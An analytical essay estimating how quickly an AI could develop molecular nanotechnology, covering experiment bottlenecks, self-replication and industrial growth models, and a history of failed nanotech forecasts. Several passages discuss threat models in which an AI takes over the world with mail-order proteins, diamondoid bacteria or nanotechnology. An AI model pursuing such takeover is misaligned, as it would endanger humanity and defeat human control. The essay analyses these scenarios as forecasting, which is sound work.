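Faster thinking changes which experiments are worth running. For an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people, working out an answer takes less time than a week-long experiment if a person could work it out in less than 100 weeks. For an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster, the limit is 10,000 weeks. Extra speed is nearly worthless, however, when only the experiment can produce the answer.

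### Replacing experiments with thought

Yudkowsky thinks better thinking can often reduce the need for experiments. He wrote in 2008 that a well-designed mind should be able to do more than a human with less data, though it would still need some. He also guessed that scientists spend so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that a speed-up of at least a thousandfold was possible "on the cognitive part of the process". In the 60-year example, thinking a thousand times faster would still leave 30 years of experiments, unless the better thinking also showed that some of them were unnecessary.

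If Anyone Builds It lists several ways in which that could happen:

- Earlier observations may already contain the answer.
- A different test may be just as reliable and much quicker.
- Many quick, unreliable tests can add up to a reliable one if they run in parallel.
- One complicated experiment can test many things at once, if the AI is good enough at untangling the results.
- The AI can build a faster laboratory. For example, it could order one bacterium with the genes to make many different drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately.
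- The AI can prepare for its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is right.

The last method, designing a machine that tolerates every possibility, works well for one uncertainty but badly for a long chain of them. If each of six steps has ten plausible versions, there are a million combinations, and a machine that tolerates all of them might be harder to invent than the intended one. An AI that tests one step at a time needs only 60 tests, but it has to run them in six rounds because each round starts from the result of the previous one.

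Building a faster laboratory looks more promising, but the AI has to do that work in the slow laboratory it starts with. If it spends three years on better equipment and then runs experiments 43 times faster, the project takes about four years in total instead of 30.3. The total cannot fall below the three years spent on the equipment, however fast the later experiments are.

The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows that researchers can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But the better methods came late, and the project still took 13 years. An AI that found those methods at the start would have saved most of that time, if the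 methods didn't depend on what people learned in the first 11 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use Einstein's theory of general relativity as an example. Astronomers tested its prediction about the bending of starlight during the eclipse of May 1919, after what the supplement counts as an eight-year wait. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

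The history supports them more than they mention. Einstein's 1911 prediction was half the correct value, and he corrected it in 1915 by improving the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. But he was looking for a simple law that applies everywhere, and astronomers had already collected decades of precise data on Mercury. Designers of molecular tools mostly know the laws they need but lack facts about particular surfaces and tools, and a single theory is unlikely to supply them all.

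Space probes are a closer comparison. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, so they put much more thought into it beforehand than programmers put into software. The same approach might work for molecular machines. But engineers build probes from parts they have already tested on the ground, and learning to build them took time. The first six probes in NASA's Ranger programme to photograph the Moon, launched between 1961 and 1964, all failed.

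### Yudkowsky's antiprediction

Yudkowsky had a more abstract reason to expect short times, which he called an "antiprediction". A man with a lottery ticket might think his chances are fifty-fifty, because he will either win or lose. Telling him he won't win sounds like a bold prediction, but it only corrects the excessive probability he gives to one outcome among millions.

Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly assume an AI will take months or decades to grow from below human ability to far above it, because human projects take that long. A week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck times (a Planck time is the shortest interval that present physics can describe), and nothing in that range makes human timescales special. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ serial operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in somewhat more than a century. He considered the range between those two figures a narrow target, so he thought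 the process would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and that a faster AI would overtake any that needed a century. He called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", and said elsewhere that his main argument would survive if the process took two years.

The conclusion depends on the range of times someone starts with. The range from the Planck time to the age of the universe spans about 61 powers of ten, and the interval from a week to a century covers less than four of them. If every power of ten were equally likely, the development time would have about a 6 percent chance of falling in that interval. If the range ran from an hour to 10,000 years instead, the chance would be about 47 percent. Most of the longer range is irrelevant, because nobody thinks an AI could build a nanofactory in a Planck time.

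Hanson objected for a related reason. Even if evolution had designed the brain badly, he argued, that would not show that large improvements were easy to find quickly. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

The antiprediction was about software improving itself, and it is even weaker when applied to a laboratory. The speed of thought could plausibly be almost anything, because designers can build many kinds of mind. But people already have direct evidence of roughly how long it takes to heat a furnace, grow bacteria or deliver a package, and these times are mostly between minutes and weeks.

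Yudkowsky does have a point that many laboratory processes are slow because people built the equipment to suit their own size and patience. Heat spreads through a piece of material in a time proportional to the square of its thickness, so a piece a tenth as thick warms up a hundred times faster. When the microscope places a pair of carbon atoms on silicon, the bonds form almost instantly, and nearly all the time goes to positioning and imaging. Once an AI had small, fast machines to experiment with, human timescales would be a poor guide to how long its experiments would take, but until then it would have to use the large, slow ones.

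### Where laboratory time goes

Much of the work in an atomic-scale laboratory is preparation. A vacuum chamber opened to the air usually needs a day or more of heating to drive water off its walls. If a project had to change the hardware inside a chamber 100 times, and each change took three days, the delays would total 300 days. With ten chambers, an AI could try ten changes at once, but it would still have to wait three days to learn from each one.

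Buying and installing a low-temperature microscope can take a year or more. A chemist or a robot must also make the molecular tools, and each redesign may require a new series of reactions. The head of the nanotechnology company who doubted that simulation could replace laboratory work also said that a newcomer would face years of preparatory chemistry and surface studies. An AI that took over an existing project could skip some of this, because several laboratories already have suitable microscopes.

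Unexpected failures are harder to plan for, and some are hard to detect. Yudkowsky, like Rintamaki, thought Drexler was too optimistic in expecting parts to fail quickly and visibly. Slow or hidden faults need long tests.

Proving that a machine is reliable also takes time. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in N operations, testers need about 3N operations in a row without a failure. A minimal assembler could tolerate one mistake in 100 million operations, so a full test would need 300 million. A microscope that made one placement a minute would take 570 years, and 1,000 such microscopes would take about seven months. Drexler's proposed arm, at a million operations a second, would finish in five minutes. An AI might shorten the microscope test by running it at a higher temperature, where heat causes more mistakes, and using the results to estimate the error rate at the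 normal temperature. This would miss failures unrelated to heat.

Hanson's case for slow progress relies more on the economy around laboratories than on the laboratories themselves. Reviewing a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he cited research on innovation to support his view that many small improvements matter more than a few big ideas. Manufacturers also often don't know how they achieve the quality they do, as he pointed out in 2008, and an AI can't learn a technique from the literature if nobody has written it down.

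When Yudkowsky asked why it would take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world, Hanson answered that the scenario assumed extreme intelligence. He said a week-old AI that had done nothing in the outside world except order proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than everyone else's. His objection is especially strong if the AI is near-human, because it would lack that intelligence.

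Hanson's argument adds a third term to the time model, for improvements that come from outside the project. If a nanotechnology project needed five years of progress by suppliers working at human speed, it would take at least five years, whatever the AI did. But Hanson also expected AI workers to spread throughout the economy, which would speed up the suppliers too. So his argument is better evidence that one group couldn't develop nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else than that the whole world would take decades.

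### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where more pilots don't help much if there are no planes. He lists five things that could run short, and each probably has an equivalent in nanotechnology.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible equivalent in nanotechnology |
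|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Vacuum chambers and furnaces |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between theories | Only about 600 attempts with molecular tools on silicon |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another move chaotically | Friction in a factory with thousands of kinds of parts |
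| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials | Permission to buy, build and run equipment |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit needs a minimum amount of energy | Heat shakes every tool tip |

Amodei expects these limits to constrain an AI badly at first, but he expects that it would gradually find ways around most of them, except the laws of physics. For example, if it couldn't get data from existing instruments, it could design a better one, or find a way to study in a dish what used to require a live animal.

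For biology, he predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He has in mind an AI well beyond near-human level, one that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or change living things, may drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Some past discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

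He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Running experiments and building new hardware involve unavoidable delays, and researchers have to repeat the cycle of building and testing a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Many cycles can run in parallel, but this doesn't shorten each one.

A tenfold gain would cut the 60-year nanotechnology project to six years. With thinking 100 times faster, the experimental work would have to go about five times faster, through some mix of better equipment and fewer tests. That seems modest compared with the 43-fold speedup in experimental work needed to finish in one year.

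AI could speed up nanotechnology less than biology. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. But on the staged route from proteins to diamond, each generation of tools has to work before anyone can use it to build the next. On the other hand, nanotechnology avoids one of biology's delays, because testing a molecular arm doesn't require a clinical trial.

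Critics have called Amodei's estimate both too fast and too slow. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but expects slower progress, because human failings and legal and institutional constraints are more binding than he allows. These obstacles might delay buying equipment and selling products more than the research, since a private laboratory can run a microscope without much outside approval.

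In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei gives too little weight to AIs much smarter than the ones he describes, and didn't see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. This doubt is reasonable for a superintelligence but has little bearing on a near-human AI, which would have to find those ways with roughly the abilities of the people who have already been looking for them.

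### Ten thousand engineers and a billion years

In the online discussion with the head of the nanotechnology company, one participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, have a billion years to think about how to invent molecular nanotechnology. They can run almost no useful experiments, and they have a total of 10³⁰ computer operations, a rough guess at what it might take to train a powerful future AI. The participant gave them about a 40 percent chance of success. The company head said they would certainly fail.

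The engineers would have 10¹³ person-years of thought but only 10³⁰ computer operations, or about 3 billion a second for each engineer, far less than a modern phone can do. They could still examine an enormous number of tool tips if they used this computing power carefully. Suppose that an accurate calculation on ten atoms takes a minute on a machine that performs a trillion operations a second, and that the number of operations needed grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms. The engineers could then do more than a billion calculations on groups of 100 atoms.

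The company head replied with another thought experiment. If someone holds up some fingers behind their back, a billion years of thought won't reveal how many. That is true because nothing the engineers know is connected to the answer. In chemistry, however, the behaviour of a clean surface follows from equations that physicists already have. But the impurities on a particular surface, or the arrangement of the last few atoms of a particular tip, are much more like the number of fingers.

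The company head also pointed out that many published experiments can't be repeated. The engineers could invent millions of theories that fit part of the literature, but without a laboratory they couldn't tell which results to discard. The proposer thought such a team, given only the books and film of 1900, could still have reinvented most of modern technology by leaving very large safety margins, and that aeroplanes would have been fairly easy. The company head called this hindsight, because everyone now knows a route to the aeroplane existed.

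The early history of flight partly supports both of them. In 1901 the Wright brothers found that their glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted. They built a small, cheap wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and had better figures within months. Other engineers who trusted the published figures would also have overestimated lift, though a cautious team could have allowed for the error by building much larger wings.

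A few experiments would help the engineers greatly. Suppose a design depends on 1,000 untested assumptions, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being right. The whole design then has only a 37 percent chance of working the first time, but on average just one assumption is wrong. A team that can test the parts separately would probably need only a few rounds to find the mistake and fix it. Without a laboratory, it might never know which part to change.

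A real AI project would fall somewhere between the billion-year team and an ordinary laboratory. The next table uses the 60-year example again, with thinking 100 times faster, and varies how many of the experiments thinking can replace. It leaves out the extra time the AI would spend thinking in place of those experiments, which would be small if it replaced only experiments whose results were easy to work out.

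| Share of experiments that thought replaces | Total with the rest at normal speed | Total with the rest ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 15.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 99% | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

Most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the company head is about which row of this table is realistic. Past laboratory work gives some evidence. Hardly anyone had ever imaged the diamond surface that Moriarty's group gave up on, so an AI that searched the literature carefully might have foreseen the problem. A fuller simulation correctly predicted which bond would break when the microscope placed carbon on silicon, so a good enough calculation could have replaced that experiment.

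The model at the Boston College microscope could not have worked out by thought alone where to find a clean patch on its sample, because the answer depended on the condition of that one piece of material. But its fruitless search lasted only 222 minutes, compared with ten months for the diamond work. If this pattern is typical, which two cases are far too few to show, thought could replace a much larger share of the time than of the experiments, and that would favour the lower rows of the table.

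## Models of growth from the first assembler to mass production

Suppose a laboratory has one working assembler the size of a bacterium. If it built one machine of its own weight every hour, and those machines could not build anything themselves, it would need about 10¹⁴ years to make a tonne of them, thousands of times the age of the universe. If every new machine also made copies of itself, the same tonne could take days.

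### Sixty doublings

A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. One machine of that weight must multiply into 10¹⁸ machines to reach a total of one tonne, which takes about 60 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from one machine to one tonne |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2.5 days |
| One day | Two months |
| One week | 14 months |
| One year | 60 years |

If the machines copied themselves every one to three hours, as Drexler calculated, they would weigh a tonne in total within about a week. After 50 of the 60 doublings they would still weigh only about a kilogram, so there would be very little to see for most of that time.

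The starting weight has little effect on the number of doublings needed. Drexler's minimal assembler of 20 million atoms would weigh about 1/2,500 as much as a bacterium, but would need only 11 more doublings. If the protein route produced a milligram of working machines at the start, 30 doublings would be enough.

It matters much more whether the machines can make all their own parts. If each machine needs one part from outside, a tonne of machines needs 10¹⁸ of those parts. The first copies may also be slow to make. If engineers spent a month on each of the first five doublings, finding faults and changing the design, they would add five months to a process that otherwise takes days.

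### What the sum leaves out

The machines need raw material and energy. The last of the 60 doublings requires half a tonne of material. To get it from the air, as Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" would, they would have to extract all the carbon from about 2.4 million cubic metres. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Producing half a tonne in an hour would therefore take about 4.6 megawatts, the average power, over day and night, of all the sunlight falling on more than two hectares of sunny ground.

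Crowding slows growth because only the machines near the surface of a solid heap can get fresh material and lose heat. If the active layer is a tenth of a millimetre thick and doubles every hour, the heap grows outward by a tenth of a millimetre an hour. At the density of water, the heap would take more than eight months to reach a tonne. A nanofactory could avoid this with internal pipes and cooling, but it would have to copy those too.

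Copying errors slow growth less than one might expect. If four out of five copies work, the population grows 1.8-fold in each cycle and reaches a tonne after 71 cycles, instead of 60 without errors. If only one in ten works, it takes about 435 cycles, or 18 days at one hour per cycle. However, machines whose copies fail this often must last a long time, because one that wears out after ten cycles would, on average, only replace itself.

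The machines become harder to control when they start making useful products, because machines in different places then need different instructions, and all of them have to stop copying themselves at the right time.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

An assembler would not have to start an industry by itself if robots had already built one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In their sequence, AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots build more robots, and finally uses nanotechnology. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

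In the first stage, AI watches workers through cameras and microphones and advises them as they work. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a doubling of output from better workers and a tripling from better management. They add another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs, and round the total to a tenfold increase. One reader doubted that office workers would add this much, because manual workers already far outnumber them worldwide. Without that doubling, the increase would be about sixfold.

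For the robot stage, they estimate how long the first doubling would take in two ways. One treats US manufacturing as a single factory that makes more factories. In 2022 it produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. They expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

Their note gives both amounts in billions, but official data show they must be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment* series puts US spending on new manufacturing buildings at $124.5 billion in 2022 alone. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private business assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of that year, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is plausible. This mistake doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio.

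The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker might do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiply this fast also need new factories, which cost more to build in a hurry, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to about a year. Their appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years".

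Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can double in half the time. In past data, production had to double between one and ten times to halve costs in the chemical industry, and about three times in the economy as a whole. Computer chips were exceptional and needed only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar guess one to five doublings. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling of the number of robots takes a year.

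| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time until a doubling takes less than a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 billion times |

Davidson and Hadshar checked whether the Earth could support this much growth. If robots used as much power as human bodies, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold. After that growth, their middle estimate of the doubling time is a few hours, and their fastest is less than a second. The fastest estimate mainly shows that a learning curve is unreliable when extended that far.

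Even the middle estimate is probably too fast, because robots also need steel, electricity and factories, and those industries are already large. Humanity's energy use, for example, could double only about nine times before reaching the same 5 percent of sunlight. If every three doublings halve the doubling time, experience in these industries would shorten it from one year to about six weeks, not a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a slower learning curve could slow overall growth.

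Nanotechnology comes last in their sequence because engineers would have a reason to make robots smaller once large robots are copying themselves at close to their maximum speed. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

### How fast ordinary industry could copy itself

Dividing the value of capital by the value of output counts a dollar of breakfast cereal as equal to a dollar of machine tools. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using US government input–output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other.

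The method finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything. In an economy with only one product, factories worth $800,000 might make $1 million of output a year and use up half of it in materials and repairs. The other half could then expand the factories by 62.5 percent a year. An economy with many industries must also make enough steel for the machines, enough machines for the steelworks, and so on. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy.

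Binder assumes full automation but otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. The table shows his results for factories that run around the clock with normal downtime. Each row adds something to the model.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1 year |
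| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

An economy can't grow this fast immediately because it starts with the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today but would be 17 percent of Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of the series, he models the transition and finds that industries grow at very different speeds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the economy also stopped burning fossil fuels, later doublings would take closer to two years than one.

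Better methods could shorten the doubling time further. In the third part, Binder considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets each industry use the cheapest production method in US tables since 1947. The central estimate then falls to between four and eight months per doubling.

These calculations show what machines could physically do if AI could replace every worker. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. A forum user who reposted it commented that the calculations reveal very little about how likely such growth is. Binder also considers incomplete automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short.

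### Energy as a speed limit

An industry can't double faster than its power supply can produce the energy needed to build a second power supply. For present solar power, this takes about a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs the solar power system that Epoch AI used as its example of a concrete forecast. It uses a thin plastic film instead of glass panels. Workers or robots roll the film out on the ground and replace it after a year.

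A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. It delivers about 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in a little over a day. Including the energy needed to make batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises this to about ten days. After adding the factories that make all this equipment, and the time needed to build them, Binder finds that the system could double every 16 days. In his other versions, doubling takes between 9 and 23 days. Some of the parts are unproven, including a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year.

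Better technology could reduce the energy needed, but thermodynamics sets a minimum for turning ore or air into a finished material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in Binder's system took only the minimum energy to make, the payback time would fall from about ten days to three.

The same limits would apply to molecular machines. Binder concludes that an economy based on nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country. If it did everything locally, its energy supply might double in several days.

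Drexler's one-hour copying time is compatible with this, because his factory starts with feedstock that is also a fuel, so other industries have already supplied the energy. The world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, or about 46,000 tonnes an hour. If nanofactories could use the same raw materials, a population that doubled every hour would need all of that supply about 16 hours after it reached one tonne. From then on, it could grow only as fast as feedstock arrived.

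The supply of feedstock also limits how far one group could get ahead. With hourly doubling, a group with a one-day lead would have 17 million times as many machines as its rival, but only while there is enough feedstock for both to keep doubling. The leader could still have an enormous advantage if it took control of the supply first.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman says waste heat is the hardest limit to overcome on Earth. A billion tonnes of nanofactories that copied themselves every hour would release heat at about 55 times the rate of humanity's present energy use, if they were as efficient as Drexler calculated. Even without nanotechnology, humanity's energy use would equal 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth after six or seven more doublings. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power,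 because much of the sunlight it collects would have warmed the ground anyway.

### What fast-breeding organisms show

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the maximum speed of growth on animals with brains. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build a complex economy. A fruit fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult in warm conditions, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A single pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Shulman makes a similar comparison and thinks doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

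One objection is that animals such as fruit flies eat molecules that other organisms have already made, so they don't have to extract metal from rock. A commenter on their note estimated that an organism living on ready-made molecules needs only about 1 megajoule to grow a kilogram, while industrial parts need about 100. If both used 10 watts per kilogram of their own weight, the organism would double in a little over a day and the industrial system in nearly four months.

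Plants weaken this objection. Duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food from carbon dioxide, water and sunlight, and still doubles in one to five days. Binder notes that the fastest algae need only a couple of hours. But these organisms take in minerals already dissolved in water, and they don't make anything like a motor or a power line. A machine that used only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen might grow as they do, but one that needed copper or nickel would also have to mine and refine the metal.

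Evolved doubling times also don't limit how fast machines could copy themselves. Another reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for vehicles. Animals also spend much of their energy staying alive, finding food and avoiding predators, which a machine in a factory would not need to do. Fruit flies prove that a complex thing can copy itself in about a day when it has the right food, but they are weak evidence about how long a machine would take to turn rock and air into a copy of itself. Binder's energy calculations are a better guide.

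### Whether robots or nanotechnology comes first

Davidson and Hadshar put robots first partly because some research can't speed up until there is more equipment for experiments. A large robot economy could build thousands of microscopes and vacuum chambers and run them day and night. In the 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill still put atomically precise manufacturing last, but they call the phase before it "autonomous replicators", which covers more than robot factories.

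However, a nanotechnology project might not need a larger economy. If a low-temperature microscope costs about a million dollars, a thousand would cost about a billion, much less than one advanced chip factory. The staged protein route could start in existing biology laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion, in which case growth could be faster from the start.

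The order therefore depends mainly on how long the research takes. If it took 3.3 years, as in the 60-year example with faster experiments, Binder's estimates imply that the economy would probably not have doubled by then. If it took 30 years, robots could have transformed industry long before the project finished. They would also shorten the project by supplying equipment for experiments that can run in parallel.

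Biology might also come first without leading to nanofactories. One commenter proposed that an AI could breed a large mass of small, fast-growing creatures, then merge them into bigger working animals, called "biorobots", through something like insect metamorphosis. These could build ordinary mines and factories without depending on worldwide supply chains. Nobody can yet design even a simple animal from scratch, and this would take far more biological knowledge than anyone has, so the plan is more plausible for a superintelligence than for a near-human AI.

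The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that these scenarios give nanotechnology too much importance. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he says that AI systems will become more capable gradually. He expects that before any AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

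If he is right, the date of the first nanofactory matters less, because people would have to deal with most of the dangers and economic effects of AI before then. They would also have better tools for developing nanotechnology, and perhaps for defending themselves against it. A participant in a later online discussion objected that nobody has a theory of how AI ability rises with investment, so a single new system might be far ahead of all the others, with no intermediate systems to prepare the world for it.

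That objection is weaker for a near-human AI, which by definition has not jumped far beyond human ability. Binder's robot economy needs only AI of about that level and existing production methods, so it could begin to grow while the same AI was still working on its first assembler. Nanotechnology would still matter for products that robots can't make by other means, such as machines small enough to work inside a cell.

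## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

People have forecast dates for molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s. Many of those dates have passed, and almost all of them were too early.

### The record since 1986

Reports of Drexler's earliest estimate differ. One reader of *Engines of Creation* took the book to predict assemblers within 30 years, while the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed it, gave Drexler's figure as under 50 years. Drexler was more definite in a 1993 contribution to *Wired*, which is in Elon University's database of predictions. He wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could do about as many calculations per second as a few of the fastest supercomputers of 1993, so his forecast for pocket computing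 was too high by a factor of a few hundred thousand.

According to the Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything*, Drexler advised in 1994 that anyone counting on the benefits of nanotechnology should allow 20 years for it to arrive, while anyone worried about a competitor getting it first should allow only 10. This was sensible advice, because expecting it too early and expecting it too late have different consequences. But more than 23 years later, the institute, which Drexler co-founded, saw no sign that anyone was close.

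A year after that, Drexler and six other futurists made predictions for the next three decades. Drexler expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen bodies by 2026. When someone later scored the group's predictions, his came last. A defender replied that if most of this happened within another 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", in a passage reprinted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He remembered a graph in which the smallest objects people could manipulate reached atomic size around 2035, but thought that newer experiments, and IBM's spelling of its name in xenon atoms, were already ahead of it. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* reports that he gave nanotechnology at least a 70 percent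 chance of causing human extinction.

He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and *On Deference* admits to choosing his worst predictions. But he kept one idea from 1999, when he wrote that a small amount of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. In his later scenarios, an AI works out that protein itself. The missed date shows that he underestimated how hard the problem was for people. It doesn't directly test his claims about superintelligence, but those also depend on his judgment of how hard the problem is.

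Phoenix (2002), in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, said that a self-copying assembler might take less than 10 years, would likely take 15, and would almost certainly exist within 30, a deadline of 2032 that has not yet passed. He also said that nobody could give a sensible timeline and that one of his main figures was an arbitrary guess.

Phoenix also made a smaller prediction that is easier to check. Researchers had just made a polio virus from scratch, and he expected someone to make a bacterium from scratch within four years. Eight years passed before Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into a bacterium, and they used an existing cell for everything else.

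The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, made a bolder forecast in 2005. In a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the center declined to say when AI would match people, because it had no expertise in AI. It did claim expertise in advanced nanotechnology, and felt safe in stating that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. By 2015, nobody had used mechanosynthesis to place a pair of carbon atoms.

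The same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2025 as the most likely date for advanced nanotechnology and predicted that it would be widely used in manufacturing by the late 2020s. The science historian James Burke wrote in 2013 that kits for making a "nano-fabricator" would spread around the world in 2040.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler, as one reader understood him | 2016 | 30 |
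| 1993 | Drexler | About 2015 | 22 |
| 1994 | Drexler | 2004 to 2014 | 10 to 20 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | By 2010 | 11 |
| 2002 | Phoenix | 2017 | 15 |
| 2005 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | By 2015 | 10 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2025 | 20 |
| 2013 | Burke | 2040 | 27 |

Until 2005, most forecasters kept predicting that nanotechnology would arrive around 2015, even as that year drew closer and hardly any of the necessary steps had happened. This differs slightly from the pattern the Foresight Institute wondered about, in which nanotechnology always appears to be about 20 years away. The forecasters' agreement is weak evidence, because they had read the same books and some had worked together.

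The Nanofactory Collaboration published a timetable with four steps:

1. Demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis.
2. Use it to build complex structures under program control.
3. Run many such operations in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many products, including another nanofactory.

It expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It finished none of the three. The 2030 date has not passed yet, but the largest carbon structure anyone has reported building this way has 18 atoms and sits on silicon.

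### How far low funding explains the misses

Some of these forecasts assumed funding that never came, so nobody knows whether they were right. Phoenix thought a government could have an assembler in five to eight years by spending a few billion dollars and perhaps employing 10,000 researchers to try many solutions at once. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* suggests that a well-funded effort might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade, but it predicts no such effort and so gives 2030 or 2040 as more likely.

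The Nanofactory Collaboration received about $4 million in donated time, equipment and grants over ten years, far less than it wanted. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Because so little work was done, the missed timetable is weaker evidence of how difficult nanotechnology is than it would be if thousands of people had tried and failed.

However, the diamond experiments stopped because of a technical problem, not a lack of money. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* reports that Moriarty's grant was for five years, and that his group gave up on diamond after ten months because it could not image the surface. A larger programme could have tried several surfaces at once, but it would still have needed a way to image them.

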